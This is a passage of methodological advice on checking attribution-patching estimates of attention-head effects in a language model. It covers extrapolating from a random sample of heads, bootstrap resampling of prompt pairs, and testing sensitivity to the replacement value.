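The estimates for the random group look accurate mainly because most of the effects are tiny. A single correlation over all the heads would hide the 12 large estimates that missed the tolerance.

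The one large effect in the random group matters more. With 1 large effect in 100 sampled heads, the best guess for all 950 is nine or ten, almost as many as the 12 that attribution patching found. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on one head, and the true number could be anywhere from 1 to about 50. Even a sample with no large effects would not rule them out. If 20 heads had large effects, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in ten. The AtP* test, which patches random groups of heads, can give a tighter limit.

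The researcher should also resample the 200 pairs of prompts and count how often each head stays among the 50 largest estimates. This needs no new runs of the model if the estimates for each pair were saved. Repeating steps 3 to 5 with a different replacement value, such as each head's average output, requires new runs. If the two replacement values produce different lists of heads, the report should give both lists and label each with its replacement value.
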